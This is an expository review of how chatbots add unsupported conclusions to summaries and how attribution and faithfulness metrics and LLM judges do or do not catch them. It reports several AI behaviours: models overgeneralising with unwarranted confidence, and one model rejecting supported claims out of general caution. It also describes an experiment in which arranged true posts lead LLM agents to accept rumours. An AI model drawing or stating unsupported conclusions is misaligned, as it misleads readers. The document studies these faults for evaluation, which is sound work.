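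Chatbots still add comments at the ends of sentences. In July 2026 someone posted a chatbot's three suggested paraphrases of a sentence about the singer Louisa Tounsia, who had appeared on the cover of a record catalogue. All three ended by explaining the image that the record company wanted to project, using the words "reflecting", "underscoring" and "highlighting". If the source reported only who was on the cover, each ending would add a conclusion about the company's motives.

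These examples can't show how often current models add conclusions. Editors chose them because they were typical of chatbots, and the page gives no count of the sentences that were fine. Since the March 2026 rule against generating article text, the examples may also come disproportionately from people who don't know or ignore Wikipedia's rules, and who are less likely to have checked the result.

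### Proposed causes

One explanation is that models learn to write the most probable prose. According to the advice page, training on large amounts of text pulls a model towards statements that would fit many subjects, so it replaces an unusual fact, such as the invention of a train-coupling device, with generic praise. This is consistent with the comments on significance, which could often be used unchanged in other articles.

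The idea that broad conclusions are simply the most probable wording fits the research summaries less well. Peters and Chin-Yee generated 400 summaries at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable wording almost every time. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a setting that allows more variety. If the idea were right, the odds should have been higher at 0.

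Another explanation is that training rewards a model for sounding helpful and insightful. After the initial training, developers usually adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones, and cite earlier research in which this kind of training made models express unwarranted confidence. They also point to ChatGPT-4.5, which generalised less than most of the other new models and which OpenAI had released only as a research preview. But it is a single model and may have differed from the others in many ways.

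The low rates for the Claude models suggest that language models don't inevitably overgeneralise when they summarise, but they don't show which part of the training made the difference. No one knows why asking for accuracy backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but acknowledge that this explanation is untested.

The EBU study cites a related argument from OpenAI researchers that training and testing reward models for guessing when they should express uncertainty. This explains fabricated facts, such as a date the model lacks, better than added conclusions. When a model links two events, it may have every fact it needs, so there may be nothing to trigger uncertainty.

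Journalists tended to attribute added conclusions to gaps between sources. A BBC reviewer complained that Gemini "tries to fill the gap with explanation" when nobody knew the answer. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants combined articles from different dates into misleading narratives. Assistants have also refused fewer questions over time, from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the EBU study.

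The results for individual questions support this only partly. Excluding sourcing problems, 46% of answers about why the United States bombed Yemen had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The question of why Zelensky doesn't wear suits also asks for a reason, but only 16% of answers to it had such problems. He has explained his clothes publicly, so an assistant can report a published reason without having to infer one. The difference between the Yemen and Zelensky results supports the theory, but the Yemen story was also complicated and changing, which could explain the errors by itself.

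Gaps between sources can't be the whole cause of added conclusions, because the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralised even when they summarised a single abstract. Gaps may still make causal links and merged identities more likely, while training may explain the broad claims and the comments on significance. None of these studies tested this by varying the gap while keeping the facts and the model the same.

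## What attribution and faithfulness measures compute

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with supporting evidence and examined 300 evaluation metrics. When checking a machine-written text against its sources, two design choices matter most for detecting added conclusions: the unit being checked (a whole summary, a sentence or something smaller) and how much of the source material can be combined to support that unit. A measure that accepts support only from a single source will reject "Reported accidents per inspector tripled", while one that allows sources to be combined can pass it.

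### The human test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), that much later work builds on. A statement S is attributable to a source P if a typical listener would agree that "According to P, S". P may consist of several passages.

Before applying the test, a rater works out what the statement means in context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that says he was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968 supports this, although it doesn't mention his age.

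The definition therefore allows some inference, including arithmetic across passages, and several passages can jointly support a statement. Another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples adds the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to get 558 minutes for the trilogy. They list it as a difficult case because the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures are for the theatrical editions. A Wikipedia editor checking a calculation would raise much the same questions.

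The instructions to raters are stricter than this suggests. Raters may not make assumptions beyond what the text conveys. If a source reports that the New York subway opened in 1904, a summary that says "late 1904" fails. A summary also fails if its wording is misleading or it leaves out important context, and raters are told to consider whether the source's author would accept it as accurate.

The formal definition largely misses implied conclusions. It requires the rater's paraphrase to be true in the same circumstances as the original statement, and what a statement only suggests doesn't affect when it is true. A rater who used only the definition could therefore pass the sentence that contrasts the United Nations' aim of peace with 160 wars, even though the instruction about misleading wording could lead a rater to fail it.

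Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries because two passages can each be attributable and still convey something different when combined, for example if the events are in the wrong order. One unsupported detail was enough to fail a summary. Five people rated each summary, and the majority decided. Among the news summaries that raters could understand, 99% of those copied from the article passed, compared with 87% of those from a system that wrote its own sentences and only 54% of the journalists' own highlights.

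Any two raters agreed on 89% of these judgements. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. On a small sample, the raters agreed somewhat less with two of the researchers (0.61), who tended to be stricter when the wording was vague. The main reason to automate the test is the time it takes, since even experienced raters needed more than four minutes per summary, or over 20 minutes for five ratings.

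### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated much of it in a benchmark called ALCE. A model answers a question from a collection of 100-word passages and may cite up to three of them for each sentence. A natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to decide whether one text entails another, then checks the citations.

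ALCE's citation recall measures whether the citations support the answer. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined into a single text, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences. Because the passages are joined, a sentence can score 1 even if no single passage supports it. If one passage gave Harrison's birth date and another the album's release date, a sentence giving his age when the album came out would score 1, just as it would if a single passage had stated his age.

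Citation precision is meant to catch unnecessary citations. A citation counts as irrelevant if two things are true:

- the cited passage doesn't entail the sentence by itself;
- the other cited passages still entail the sentence without it.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and the answer's precision is the average over its citations. When a sentence needs two passages together, removing either one breaks the support, so both citations score 1. A conclusion that no source states can therefore get perfect recall and precision if the sources jointly entail it. This was sensible for ALCE, because Gao and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers draw on several passages, but it makes the measure unsuitable for enforcing a rule like Wikipedia's ban on synthesis.

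Gao and colleagues compared these scores with human judgements using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa between ALCE's automatic scores and human judgments was 0.70 for citation recall and 0.53 for citation precision. The NLI model matched the human verdict 85% of the time on recall and 78% on precision, where its inability to recognise partial support caused errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't cover mathematics or multi-step reasoning, so these figures are little evidence of how well ALCE handles the harder cases of joint support.

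Researchers still use ALCE, for example in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), and its two measures are now standard. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 benchmarks for systems that write research reports, and ten of them use citation recall, citation precision or both. These benchmarks replace the NLI model with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade another text. In ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark the paper studies, the judge can award half credit when only a source's title is available. A title may show that a source is relevant but seldom shows that it draws a particular conclusion.

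### Atomic facts

A sentence in ALCE gets no credit if any part of it lacks support. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, considered this too coarse, because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. Their measure splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia:

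FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

A model's score is the average over its responses, excluding those in which it declined to answer. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies, and the search assistant Perplexity scored 71%.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether a fact has support, that all facts matter equally, and that the knowledge source contains no conflicting or overlapping information. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. A summary of several documents may not meet them, because people often dispute whether the documents support a conclusion, and that conclusion may matter more than everything else in the text. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic facts each. If 34 facts in one biography were accurate and the 35th was an unfounded accusation, the biography would score 97%.

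The formula depends only on whether the knowledge source supports a fact, so in principle several passages can support it jointly. But the checker has to find all the relevant passages, and even a person can miss one. One annotator wrongly marked as unsupported the claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, because the information was on Wikipedia's page about *Românul* and not on the page about Arbore.

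When two annotators checked the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model had written the biographies. The automated version estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%. This is weaker evidence of its accuracy on single claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

FActScore's formula is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version, and *HalluScan* (2026) calculates the same proportion with an LLM judge. But its judge may use general knowledge as well as the supplied text, so it can pass a well-known fact that the documents don't contain.

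### Sentence-level scorers

An older family of measures compares summaries with their sources sentence by sentence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes an NLI model that was given a whole document and a three-sentence summary. The model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. NLI models of the time were trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and performed poorly on longer texts.

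SummaC therefore runs the model on every pair of one source sentence and one summary sentence. For each summary sentence it keeps the highest probability of entailment, and then it averages these:

SummaC score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

N is the number of summary sentences, and Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. In the example, the highest probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would have been 0.985.

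This is even stricter than requiring single-source support, because one sentence of the source must entail the whole summary sentence. A sentence about Marie Curie's birth and death would score low if the source mentioned them in separate sentences, though any Wikipedia editor would accept it. A trained variant, SummaC-Conv, uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence, not only the highest, but each still comes from comparing it with a single source sentence. SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

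AlignScore, from 2023, loosens the restriction. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore divides the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words), finds the chunk that best supports each summary sentence, and averages the scores across sentences. It can recognise that two facts jointly support a conclusion only if both are in the same chunk, so the same conclusion could pass or fail depending on where the source is divided.

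*MiniCheck* (2024) trained small models to "recognize synthesis of information across sentences". Here "synthesis" means that several sentences together support a claim, which the checker should accept, rather than the fault Wikipedia uses the word for. The best of these models matched the accuracy of GPT-4, then a leading model, and this kind of checker cost about 400 times less to run.

The sentence-level approach is still used because it takes less compute. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tests NLI scorers as a lightweight alternative to LLM judges, and *Thomson* (2026) evaluates a new model on two of the datasets that Laban and colleagues collected. For long answers with citations, however, most evaluations now use LLM judges.

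### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read a whole document at once, so what counts as support depends mainly on its instructions. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used several judges to decide whether models' answers kept to a supplied document. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it, so the biography with 34 accurate facts and one unfounded accusation would fail.

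Under one of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues selected, the judge must find an excerpt that fully entails each sentence. The judge may combine several excerpts if one isn't enough, so joint support counts. The judge must also be "very strict" and use no outside knowledge unless it is truly trivial.

However, the same prompt exempts sentences that need no support, and its examples include opinions. This could let through comments like those journalists objected to in news answers, such as Copilot's description of Keir Starmer's promises as "a comprehensive plan". A judge that classified the phrase as an opinion would not check it for support. The benchmark also avoids requests that call for mathematical or logical reasoning, so it probably does little to test conclusions that combine several facts.

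In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), by Leung, Lumer and colleagues, judges check each claim against one citation at a time, so a claim that needs two citations together fails on both. Under the prompt in *CLATTER* (2025), by contrast, part of a claim counts as supported if it "can be inferred from the document", and the judge must decide how much inference to allow.

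Two LLM judges can thus reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence without either making a mistake. Schreieder and colleagues found that 64% of the studies they reviewed allowed several citations for one claim. They warn that evaluation methods developed mainly for question answering may be inadequate for tasks involving reasoning over multiple sources.

### Scoring the four plant summaries

The table applies these measures to the invented summaries of Source 1, which gives the numbers of inspectors, and Source 2, which gives the numbers of accidents. The results were worked out by hand. They assume a checker that does arithmetic correctly, requires strict entailment and reads "as" to mean "during the same period". They also assume that each sentence of Version 1 cites its own source and that the other versions cite both. A real NLI model would give probabilities between 0 and 1.

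| Version | AIS | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | FActScore | SummaC | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The four figures, side by side | Pass | (1 + 1)/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | Pass |
| 2. "As the plant halved its inspectors…" | Uncertain | 1/1 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 0/1 = 0 | Pass |
| 3. The cuts caused the rise | Fail | 0/1 = 0% | 0/2 = 0% | 2/3 = 67% | 0/1 = 0 | Fail |
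| 4. Accidents per inspector tripled | Pass | 1/1 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% | 0/1 = 0 | Pass |

Version 4 passes most of the measures because the two sources together entail the ratio, though neither does alone. ALCE's recall is therefore 1, and its precision is also 1 because removing either citation would leave the sentence unsupported. Only SummaC rejects it, though a judge that checked one citation at a time would too. A pass is the right result for a reader who wants to know whether the ratio follows from the documents, but it is misleading for one who wants to know whether either document contains it.

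Version 1 has no added conclusion and gets a perfect score. But if the writer put both citations after each of its sentences, only two of the four citations would be relevant, and citation precision would fall to 50%. Version 1 would then have lower citation precision than Version 4, even though it only repeats the sources' figures.

Version 2 passes FActScore because its suggestion that the cuts led to the accidents never becomes a claim to check. A splitter would probably produce "The plant halved its inspectors" and "Reported accidents rose by half", each supported by a single source. It might add that the two changes happened during the same period, which is also correct and makes the score 3/3. Including the causal claim would lower the score to 2/3, or to 3/4 if the claim about timing is also on the list. ALCE and FACTS Grounding keep the sentence whole, but a checker that reads "as"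 to mean "while" will find it supported. Under AIS, the result depends on whether raters think "as" is misleading.

SummaC does give Version 2 a score of 0, but this is because no single source sentence covers both inspectors and accidents. A more careful sentence that gave all four figures without "as", and so without implying a cause, would also score 0. A low SummaC score on a sentence that combines two sources therefore doesn't mean that SummaC has detected an added conclusion.

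Version 3 states its conclusion explicitly, and the four figures are consistent with other causes, so a strict entailment model should flag it. Its FActScore would still be 67% if the splitter lists the cut, the rise and the causal link as separate facts, because the first two are true. That is higher than ChatGPT's average for biographies. A judge with looser instructions might accept the whole sentence if it counted a plausible explanation as inferable from the documents.

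### When splitting drops the conclusion

Measures based on atomic facts rely on a rule that *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) states explicitly: a source entails a sentence if and only if it entails every atomic fact in the sentence. The rule holds only if the atomic facts together contain everything in the sentence. If a splitter reduces Version 3 to "The plant cut its inspectors" and "Reported accidents rose", the score rises from 67% to 100% because the sources entail both facts. But the sources still don't entail that one caused the other. The splitter has dropped the word "caused", which is easy to lose when each fact has to stand alone, since it describes a relation between them.

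The two sentences about the United Nations show the same problem with shorter words, "but" and "only". Both sentences can be split into the UN's objective and the number of wars since its creation. Neither atomic fact includes these words, so both sentences score 2/2, though they imply opposite conclusions.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) make this argument about stories in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. Every event in a retelling can be true while the order suggests the wrong cause. They built a test called MontageLie from such retellings and propose a measure, DoveScore, that checks the order of events as well as the facts. DoveScore would not help with Version 2, because nothing in it is out of order.

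The best reply is that splitters can extract relations as claims too. The definition of an atomic fact allows this, since "the cuts caused the rise" is one piece of information. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a model to list the relations in a sentence, including causes, sequences in time and contrasts, before splitting it. For Version 3, the list would contain the causal link, and the checker would find no support for it. For the first UN sentence, the list would contain the contrast that "but" expresses. The checker would then have a claim to examine, though it is harder to decide whether sources support a contrast than whether they support a number.

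*DecMetrics* (2025) offers a way to detect when a splitter has dropped something. It puts the atomic claims back together and uses an NLI model to estimate whether they entail the original text. "The plant cut its inspectors" and "Reported accidents rose" do not entail Version 3, so a low score should indicate that part of its meaning is missing.

Extracting the relation won't help much if the scoring rule gives it little weight among dozens of accurate facts. The rule in *CLATTER* avoids this by rejecting a claim if any part of it lacks support, so Version 3 would fail outright.

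These repairs work for stated conclusions but are much less reliable for implied ones. The prompt that lists relations gives "X happened while Y occurred" as an example of a relation in time, and a model would probably treat the "as" in Version 2 the same way. The sources support that relation, and the extracted claims would entail the sentence on its temporal reading, so the completeness test would find nothing missing. Version 1 under the heading "Effects of the staff cuts" is even harder to check, because its sentences contain no connecting word to extract. Somebody has to write down the conclusion that readers are likely to draw and test that as well. The checker must then decide which juxtapositions imply something, as Wikipedia's editors already argue about, because writing down every conceivable suggestion would lead to harmless sentences being flagged.

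### How well the judges agree with people

On some tasks, LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a judge assessed whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims, and kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every pair of raters. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 between a judge and the majority of three annotators on five tasks, most of which concerned faulty citations.

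Agreement was lower when Leung and colleagues made the task difficult by introducing factual errors and misleading citations into about 60% of the claims in a long report. Kappa for factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across eight judge models. The differences between them were within the margin of error, so a more expensive judge brought no clear benefit. A person reviewed the verdicts of six models to produce the reference labels. Where those six disagreed about factual support, none matched the person's final label more than 67% of the time.

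The results are worse for whole answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes an updated version of FACTS Grounding that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. On 320 answers rated by people, Gemini was right 76% of the time and GPT-5 was right 72% of the time. A judge that approved every answer would have been right about 79% of the time, because most of the answers were fully supported. The published precision and recall imply that 68 answers contained something unsupported. Gemini approved 35 of these and GPT-5 approved 22, but GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 supported answers.

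One wrong verdict can change the result for a whole answer. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences. The best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the dataset. If a judge made independent errors on 10% of sentences, it would make at least one error in about 65% of ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends treating any single verifier's verdict as uncertain. None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026, which may do better.

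When a model judge disagrees with a human annotator, the model isn't always wrong. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator had accepted. The researchers attribute this to the model applying their "overstated" category more strictly than the annotator. Overstatement is close to an added conclusion, and a careful Wikipedia editor might have agreed with the model on some of the 12.

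High agreement between a judge and human annotators can also hide a fault that neither was shown. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that checks legal answers claim by claim. Its checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. But the annotators saw only the claims that the system had extracted and couldn't label any it had missed, so the 87.5% is an upper limit, as *GANDR* acknowledges. With Version 2, the checker and the annotators could agree perfectly that inspectors halved and that reported accidents rose by half, without anyone considering whether the sentence implied that the cuts caused the accidents.

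## Tests in which every fragment is true

A direct test for added conclusions would use texts whose facts are all correct and whose only fault is the way they fit together. Several experiments come close to this. The invented plant summaries illustrate three abilities that such a test could measure:

- catching a link that the text asserts without support (Version 3, "The cuts in inspectors caused the rise in reported accidents");
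- catching a link that the text only implies (Version 2, "As the plant halved its inspectors, reported accidents rose by half");
- noticing that a conclusion is new although it follows from the sources (Version 4, "Reported accidents per inspector tripled").

Researchers have tested how well models detect asserted and implied links, but the tests often use links that the source contradicts. Wikipedia's editors more often argue about links that the sources don't mention. Nobody appears to have tested whether a checker can detect that a valid conclusion is not stated in the sources.

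### Links that a text asserts

Tokyo has about 14 million people, and Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Explaining the city's population by the mountain's height would be absurd, but a checker that looked up the two facts separately would find no error. Chiang and Lee (2024) used this example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* to describe a fault that neither they nor earlier researchers had tested for.

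Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, came closer to such a test. They started from claims that people had already verified against a clinical trial report, a table or a chart. GPT-5-mini listed the facts stated directly in the evidence, some broader interpretations, and the relationships between the facts. It then changed one relationship or interpretation, kept the facts the same, and wrote a false claim based on the change. In one table, for example, one version of a method had the highest score, and the altered interpretation was that versions of this method scored highest in every setting. People then removed ambiguous and accidentally true claims, which left about 200 for each type of evidence.

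The table gives some of the results for clinical trials. An ordinary false claim differs from the evidence in one obvious way, such as a changed number.

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False combinations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |

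All eight commercial models in the study were worse at rejecting false combinations than at rejecting ordinary false claims, for every type of evidence. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a smaller drop, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the supported claims about trials. Liu and colleagues attribute its results to general caution.

The researchers argue that models tend to check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if that part has support. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts fitted together did. The researchers also instructed Gemini to split each claim into parts and reject the claim if any part lacked support. It then caught more false combinations but also rejected more supported claims, so the instruction mostly changed which mistakes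 Gemini made.

These claims differ from typical synthesis because the evidence contradicts them. Source 1 and Source 2, for example, neither confirm nor rule out that the cuts caused the accidents. The instructions to GPT-5-mini also banned causal claims, so the test contains nothing like Version 3. The test is better evidence about claims that overstate a finding, like the research summary that turned a 26-week result into a general statement about a diabetes drug.

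An LLM judge may also overlook an unsupported link by supplying the missing reason itself. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) planted defects in 300 cases sampled from their collection of research reports and measured how often various judges preferred the damaged version. One kind of defect damaged the warrant, the step that connects the evidence to the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 preferred reports with damaged warrants unusually often, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that models optimised for reasoning tend to repair such gaps as they read. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were much harder to fool than DeepSeek-V3, the weakest judge.

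However, *ReportLogic* assesses a report's internal logic, not whether its sources contain the argument. A report that carefully explained how fewer inspectors must have led to more accidents could score well and still break Wikipedia's rule.

Some recent grading prompts have labels that would warn a reader about Version 3. In *ElementCheck* (2026), the judge examines relationships between parts of a sentence and can answer "not enough evidence" when the evidence mentions both things but doesn't confirm the relationship. The prompt in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) has one label for overstated claims, including those that state a cause where the results show only an association, and another, "interpretation", for explanations that the results neither confirm nor refute.

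The rules in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) are more permissive, because they count a causal claim as partly supported if a chain of causes links the cause to the effect. If one source reported that the cuts had delayed repairs and another that delayed repairs had caused accidents, the claim that the cuts caused accidents could count as partly supported. A Wikipedia editor would call that claim synthesis unless a source had made the whole connection.

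### Two people merged into one

Chiang and Lee left causal links for later work and tested a simpler fault, in which a text combines true facts about different people with the same name. A biography generated by one of Meta's Llama 2 models said that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and the one who died in 1970 was an American football figure. The biography scored 100% on FActScore, which checks each fact separately.

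"Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies" studies biographies that mix up people with the same name. In its test, models wrote a biography for each of 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, using five retrieved passages per name. Its measure, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, matches each group to one person's Wikipedia page, and checks the whole group against that page alone. If a biography says a swimmer died in 1970 when it was a namesake who did, it loses credit because the swimmer's page doesn't support that claim.

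When people did the checking, Llama's average score fell from 94.8% under FActScore to 78.4% under D-FActScore, and ChatGPT's fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. With automated checking, Llama's average fell from 95.3% to 86.4%, a drop a little over half as large. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

Merging the swimmer and the other man adds the conclusion that they are one person, which appears in no source. D-FActScore can detect this because each man has his own Wikipedia page, which shows which facts belong together. A checker has no similar guide to whether two facts about a plant are cause and effect.

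### True events in the wrong order

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Mike was violent towards Amy, she broke up with him, and she later went out with John. If a retelling puts her going out with John before the violence, Amy seems to have provoked Mike.

The MontageLie test contains 1,303 items, each with a long source (a television transcript or a literary text) and a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then rewrote the shuffled events as a smooth story, under instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones before it. Each item has four false versions of the summary, which get harder to detect as fewer pairs of events are out of order. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so an "easy" version would have 36 to 40 pairs in the wrong order and an "extreme" version three to six.

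The results are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gets 50% and a perfect checker gets 100%.

| Difficulty | Pairs out of order | GPT-4o-mini, whole text | AlignScore | FActScore | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 68.8% | 56.5% | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Medium | 55–65% | 66.4% | 56.9% | 51.1% | 68.3% |
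| Hard | 30–40% | 63.2% | 56.8% | 50.2% | 65.8% |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 58.6% | 56.3% | 49.7% | 57.9% |
| Average | – | 64.2% | 56.6% | 50.5% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, because shuffling leaves every fact intact. AlignScore, which checks sentences against chunks of the source, did only slightly better. The best existing method was having GPT-4o-mini grade the whole text at once.

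DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own measure. It divides the facts in a summary into events and descriptions, checks them all, and then compares the order of the supported events with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here α is the share of facts that are events, E is the share of events that are supported, and D is the share of descriptions that are supported. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but 7 of the 28 event pairs are in the wrong order, its FActScore is 100% and its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 80%.

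The extreme level may be so hard because small errors in checking the facts can hide a small change in their order. Under the formula, a false summary with only three of the 28 pairs out of order would score about 91%. A correct summary would score 90% if the checker wrongly rejected one of its eight events.

DoveScore beat FActScore, which ignores order, by almost 15 points with the same underlying model. But it was only about one point better than GPT-4o-mini grading the whole text, and slightly worse at the extreme level.

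The judges in this test were small or are now old. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and the largest of the others had 70 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. Qwen 3, for example, scored 50.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 63.5% at 32 billion. A leading model of late 2026 would probably do better, but nobody appears to have published MontageLie results for one.

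A source that gives the true order of events contradicts a MontageLie text, so the test measures misrepresentation of a source more than synthesis. Such a text closely resembles ChatGPT's mistake about when police reopened the murder investigation in the Peter Sullivan case. It is less like the sentence about the United Nations and 160 wars, which puts no event out of order.

### Stories that shift responsibility

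Rewriting can also change who seems responsible without contradicting the source. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small, fairly recent models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrite about 2,000 news articles, each as both a summary and a short story told by an assigned narrator, such as a witness or the perpetrator. The two models that had not written a given text then checked it for several kinds of distortion. In one, a stated cause disappears, so that "died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths".

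A claim-by-claim check found nothing that contradicted the article in 562 of the 1,445 stories about harmful events. In 34% of those 562, at least one of two judges found that the story changed who did what to whom or weakened a cause. The judges agreed on such a change in only 27 stories, just under 5%, so the larger figure depends heavily on the stricter judge.

The results for summaries are more reassuring, as both judges found the same distortion of responsibility in only 0.4% of them, compared with 6.4% of stories. But these distortions mostly involve connections that a rewrite loses, whereas synthesis adds one. Summaries and stories both often included facts or judgements that were not in the article, which is closer to adding a conclusion.

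The three researchers also relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed. Their agreement was modest (kappa = 0.38) where the dispute was about whether a distortion had occurred, and slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.07) where it was about whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how well people agree in general. But they suggest that people can agree that a text has changed the meaning and still disagree about whether the change was justified.

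A judge can also look for misleading truths directly. The grading prompt in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) includes "paltering", which it defines as making statements that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. This definition would cover a story that left out the perpetrator. It fits the United Nations sentence less well, because that sentence misleads by adding the word "but".

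### True posts that suggest a rumour

Another experiment, reported in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), tested models as readers. It used 1,090 rumours about six events discussed on Twitter, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. For each rumour, a model selected true material and arranged it as a series of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. Fourteen models then read the posts. Each gave its own interpretation before seeing the rumour and judging whether the posts supported it.

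Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. The average was 74.4% for the commercial models and 70.3% for the open ones. In the Sydney case, the posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't establish that everyone counted was a hostage. The model had merged two groups, much as ChatGPT did when it confused the weather disasters researchers had recorded with the ones they had studied.

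Hu and colleagues ran each model five times per rumour and took the majority verdict, but groups of models still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours. A separate judge given the original posts and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. Majority voting corrects mistakes that differ between runs, but here a model could make the same inference from the same posts every time, so agreement between runs added little evidence.

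This experiment is closer to Wikipedia's rule than the others in one respect, because the posts didn't establish the rumours and the researchers excluded material that stated them outright. But it measures whether a model draws the suggested conclusion, not whether it would flag a text for suggesting it. A checker that readily draws the conclusion itself is presumably less likely to flag the text.

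The acceptance rates are also weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because these posts were arranged to mislead. The newest model was Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, and the open models, including the judge, had at most 14 billion parameters. The models had to answer "true" or "false" and could not call the evidence insufficient, which may have raised the rates.

### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues then built a monitor that looks for a single post that establishes the claim. GPT-4.1-mini gives each post one of four labels. A post grounds the claim if the claim must be true whenever the post is accurate. A suggestive post makes the claim plausible without establishing it. Other posts undermine the claim or are irrelevant. The monitor then calculates how strongly the posts as a whole promote the claim:

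promotion = (grounding + suggestive − undermining posts) ÷ half the number of posts, rounded up

The monitor limits promotion to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if it is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the claim. In the plant example, one post might give the numbers of inspectors and another the numbers of accidents. Both posts make it plausible that the cuts caused the accidents, so promotion is 2 ÷ 1, which the monitor reduces to 1. Neither post grounds the claim, so the monitor raises an alarm.

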